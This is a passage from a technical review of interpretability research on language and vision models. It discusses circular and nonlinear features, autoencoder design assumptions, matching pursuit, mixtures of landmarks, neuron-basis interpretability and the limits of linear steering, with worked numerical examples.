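Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such concepts in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their definition excludes two-dimensional features that can be split into two independent numbers, as latitude and longitude could be, or into alternatives that never occur together, as dog breeds could be. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its space splits it in either way. A circle is irreducible because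 its two coordinates depend on each other.

To find irreducible features, researchers grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Experiments that changed these circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

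A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many separate directions. The four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct any point on the unit circle with at most two active features. But a point at 45 degrees needs two activations of 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a feature pointing directly at it needs a single activation of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many directions spread around the circle, which can look like many separate concepts.

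Circles are compatible with addition between concepts. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in the space. They describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions.

Adding points on a circle can still make an autoencoder activate the wrong feature. Suppose an image encoder represents the direction a car faces as a point on a circle, with (1, 0) for a car facing right and (0, 1) for a car facing the camera. The average of these two vectors is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the direction for a car facing diagonally. If a composite of the two pictures had this average as its embedding, it would pass a test of additivity perfectly, but the autoencoder would activate a feature for an orientation that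 neither picture contains. The vectors for two cars facing opposite ways would cancel out.

### The geometry built into each autoencoder

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every autoencoder design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept in the middle of a range. If small, medium and large dogs lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a feature that is active above 1.5 responds to both medium and large dogs. A feature in the opposite direction that responds to medium dogs also responds to small ones.

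In TopK, a feature is active only if its activation is among the k largest, so the region where it is active depends on all the other features and can have a more complicated shape. TopK can therefore separate some concepts that a flat boundary cannot, provided they differ in angle. Its weakness is that the number of active features is fixed. If redness varies along one direction and the appearance of a face along ten, three active features are too many for redness and too few for the face. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the number can vary with the concept.

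Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data, on activations from real models in partly controlled experiments, and on large natural datasets. Autoencoders systematically missed concepts that did not fit the assumptions built into their design. SpaDE, a new design that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, found concepts that the others had missed.

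This further weakens comparisons between encoders. DINOv2 may seem to lack CLIP's concept of Brazil only because it represents the concept in a way the autoencoder cannot detect. Training autoencoders of different designs might settle this, but repeated runs of the same one would not.

### Extracting features one after another

*From Flat to Hierarchical* deals with concepts that form a tree, such as "dog" and "cat" under "animal". It assumes that directions at different levels of the tree are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. An ordinary autoencoder calculates all its activations at once, so overlapping siblings can trigger each other. The paper's alternative puts matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, inside an autoencoder:

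1. Start with the whole embedding as the residual $r$.
2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every dictionary direction, and choose the direction $d$ with the highest result.
3. Add $d\cdot r$ to that feature's activation, and subtract $(d\cdot r)\,d$ from $r$.
4. Repeat with the new residual.

Let "animal" be (0, 0, 1), "dog" (1, 0, 0) and "cat" (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of a cat has the embedding animal + 0.6 cat, or (0.48, 0.36, 1). Taking the dot products at once gives 1 for "animal", 0.6 for "cat" and a false 0.48 for "dog". Matching pursuit first picks "animal", which leaves (0.48, 0.36, 0). It then picks "cat" at 0.6, which leaves nothing, so "dog" stays at zero. A threshold of 0.5 would also remove the false reading, but it would miss a faint dog in another picture.

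Each step of matching pursuit makes the residual perpendicular to the direction just chosen and reduces its squared length by $(d\cdot r)^2$. More steps therefore never worsen the reconstruction, and a user can run extra steps on a crowded picture without retraining. Like TopK, matching pursuit picks the same features from a halved embedding, apart from the effect of any learned offset. With enough steps, it could also find the features of both pictures in a composite.

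*From Flat to Hierarchical* applied matching pursuit to synthetic hierarchies, CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP and DINOv2, it found features that an ordinary sparse autoencoder misses because they can be detected only after the algorithm has subtracted others. Some of the features in CLIP responded to both images and text.

Choosing the best direction at each step can also miss the separate features in an embedding. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "snow" is (0, 1), and the dictionary also contains "dog in snow" at (0.71, 0.71). For the embedding (1, 1), the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks "dog in snow" and stops, even though the dictionary contains both "dog" and "snow". This may be one reason matching pursuit reconstructed the data best in *SynthSAEBench* but had poor features.

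### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a larger departure from single directions in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They began with an autoencoder of 32,000 features, trained on the patch vectors of a DINOv2 model. With eight active features per patch, it reached an R² above 0.88. But some features came in opposite pairs, and features useful for the same task clustered, so the dictionary did not look like a set of nearly perpendicular directions. The patch vectors of a single photograph also formed a smooth surface with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed information about position.

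They propose that a patch vector is a sum of weighted averages. A patch showing a rabbit might combine one average over kinds of animal, one over colours and one over textures, each lying close to a landmark such as "rabbit", "brown" or "fluffy". If $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ in group $i$, then

$$x = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

where only a few groups take part at once. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points one can reach by taking one point from each shape and adding them.

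Attention is the main theoretical reason to expect sums of weighted averages. Each attention head outputs an average of the patches' "value" vectors, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds these outputs together. But the value vectors come from the picture, so this argument does not show that the landmarks being averaged stay the same across pictures. It also leaves out that a transformer layer adds its input to this result and applies a further nonlinear step.

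The empirical evidence is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues emphasise. They found that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the region where real vectors lie, whereas a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to it. Many curved arrangements would give this result. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the Minkowski-sum hypothesis fits the finding only if patches use different groups of landmarks or fill only part of the possible space.

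They also rebuilt patch vectors as averages of landmarks, using a single group. With ten landmarks per image, the error was lower than the autoencoder's. This is impressive for such a restricted method, but it had the advantage of choosing new landmarks for each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The landmarks tended to be active together in blocks, as expected if they belonged to separate groups.

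If the hypothesis is right, moving an embedding towards "rabbit" should make it more like a rabbit only until it reaches the landmark, and going further should make it less like one. Observing such a peak would not rule out single directions, because a perfectly linear encoder can also produce it. Suppose a linear encoder gives every photograph a shared vector $m$ and adds a perpendicular vector $d$ of the same length for rabbits. A rabbit photo is then $m + d$, and its cosine similarity to $m + s\,d$ is 0.71 at $s = 0$, 1 at $s = 1$, and 0.89 at $s = 3$.

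The hypothesis has a more serious consequence for autoencoders, because Fel and colleagues prove that one generally cannot recover the groups from a layer's activations alone. For example, suppose two concepts have three values each. The corners of an equilateral triangle represent the values of one, and the corners of the same triangle turned upside down represent the values of the other. Adding a corner of each triangle gives seven possible points, the six corners of a regular hexagon and its centre. Three yes-or-no concepts whose directions are the first triangle's sides give the same seven points. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find out which set of concepts the network uses.

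### Would composites tell the accounts apart?

If each head divides its attention equally between a dog and a bicycle, its output is the average of its output for the dog and its output for the bicycle. The mixture account therefore predicts averaged composites at least as well as the linear hypothesis does. An average and a sum are identical after scaling to length 1, so the cosine in the canvas test cannot distinguish the two accounts.

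The contributions before scaling could distinguish three simple cases, which lead to different predictions. In the first, every concept adds at full strength. In the second, concepts add in proportion to the area they cover, as in an encoder that averages over patches. In the third, concepts in the same group share a total weight of 1, while concepts in different groups do not compete. The table shows each part's predicted contribution as a fraction of its contribution when it appears alone, with contributions measured relative to a blank canvas. Parts shown together cover equal areas, and a part shown alone fills the frame.

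| Parts of the composite | Full-strength sum | Sum by area | Mixture of landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and bicycle (same group) | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Dog, bicycle and chair (same group) | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Dog and empty beach (different groups) | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |

The last row is the useful one because the second and third cases differ only there. A real test would need many pairs of each kind, since we do not know in advance which concepts belong to the same group. It would also need vectors from before the encoder's final normalisation, because that step largely fixes their length. Fel and colleagues did not test composites, and their evidence concerns individual patches, not whole-image embeddings.

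The monkey neurons and the classifier VGG-16 both came close to averaging, so existing results favour averaging over full-strength addition, at least outside vision transformers. Since VGG-16 has no attention heads, averaging is weak evidence that attention causes it.

### Recovering a curve from straight pieces

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines whether an autoencoder's straight directions can still reveal curved structures. Goodfire trained autoencoders on synthetic data containing shapes such as spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. The features represented the shapes in three ways, depending on how many directions each reconstruction used.

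In "shattering", each feature covers one spot on the shape, so a clock face would have a separate feature for every hour. In "compact capture", a few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape. For a circle, these can be four arrows pointing up, down, left and right. "Dilution" lies between the two, with features that cover overlapping regions of different sizes.

Autoencoders trained on real networks showed dilution. In one example, a curve represents temperature, and a feature for cold weather is active at one end while a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but you can't tell from either label that both features belong to one scale.

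Goodfire then grouped features by statistical patterns in when they are active, and examined the space that each group spans. This recovered many curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B that no one had specified in advance. Engels and colleagues used a similar method, but grouped features by the similarity of their directions.

Dilution might also explain part of the instability of image features across training runs. If two autoencoders cover the same curve with different sets of directions, matching features one by one would give low similarities even though both found the curve. Comparing the spaces spanned by whole groups of features could test this. If these spaces agree much better than the individual features do, the instability comes partly from how the autoencoder divides a structure that the encoder has. Nobody seems to have tried this on the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues,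 where most of the instability was in rarely used features.

### The case for reading neurons directly

The accounts so far replace single directions with richer shapes. In late 2026, a group of researchers argued that interpretability should return to a simpler unit, the individual neuron. Here, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each vector separately between the attention steps. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the vector passing through the network.

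As a working hypothesis, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) rejects the usual objection that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is the leading explanation for such mixing. Part of the paper's evidence comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of a particular kind, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

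Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as a single function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in another Qwen model's expert blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They still consider some neurons to have several unrelated meanings.

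In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead of only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

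Other findings support neurons as a basis, but with limits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is hard to read through even if each neuron is clear.

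The challenge applies only partly to image embeddings. The result on the last layer of the original InceptionV1 is relevant to one kind of embedding, because the averaged activations of that layer's neurons form the vector that the classifier uses. The other evidence comes from language models. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 produce their embeddings differently, and the entries of their final vectors are not MLP neurons.

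A base-size vision transformer has 36,864 MLP neurons (12 layers of 3,072), but the vectors passed between its layers have only 768 entries. Even if each neuron had exactly one job, at most 768 of the neurons' contributions to these vectors could be mutually perpendicular. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that there is probably something like superposition in the vectors passed between layers, but not in the MLP neurons.

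There is also little reason to expect the entries of a CLIP embedding to stand for concepts, because CLIP's training depends only on dot products between embeddings, which stay the same if all image and text embeddings are rotated together. Olson and colleagues found that none of DINOv2's original dimensions matched a category of objects, but hundreds of autoencoder features did.

In the neuron account, an embedding is also a sum of directions, but the network's own neurons supply the dictionary, so no one has to learn a separate one. An experiment on an image encoder could compare a sparse autoencoder's directions with the vectors that neurons in the last few layers add to the sum. Close matches would suggest that the autoencoder had found units the encoder uses.

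### How far a straight line goes

Defenders of the linear account can accept that curved structures exist and still argue that straight directions approximate them well locally. On a circle of radius 1, taking a straight step instead of a 10-degree turn ends 0.015 from the right point. For a 60-degree turn, the error is 0.53. A direction can therefore describe a small change in a picture well, even if the full range of the concept forms a curve. Goodfire also considers direction-based methods useful as long as one knows their limits.

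Adding a second picture to the frame moves CLIP's embedding a long way, to about 52 degrees from the embedding of either picture alone for ImageNet composites. Addition would therefore have to hold over long distances to predict a composite's embedding. Even if it failed, some directions could still work well for small edits.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a stronger reason to be cautious about edits inside a network. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Critics could object that vectors optimised for this purpose are unnatural, but Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Hewitt also grants that adding directions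 often works well in practice.

These failures depend on the layers that process the vector after the edit, so they don't affect a final image embedding, which has no layers after it. Edits to patch vectors partway through an encoder, or to the patch vectors that LLaVA receives from CLIP, do pass through later layers. Researchers therefore have to test combinations of these edits, even if each edit works on its own.
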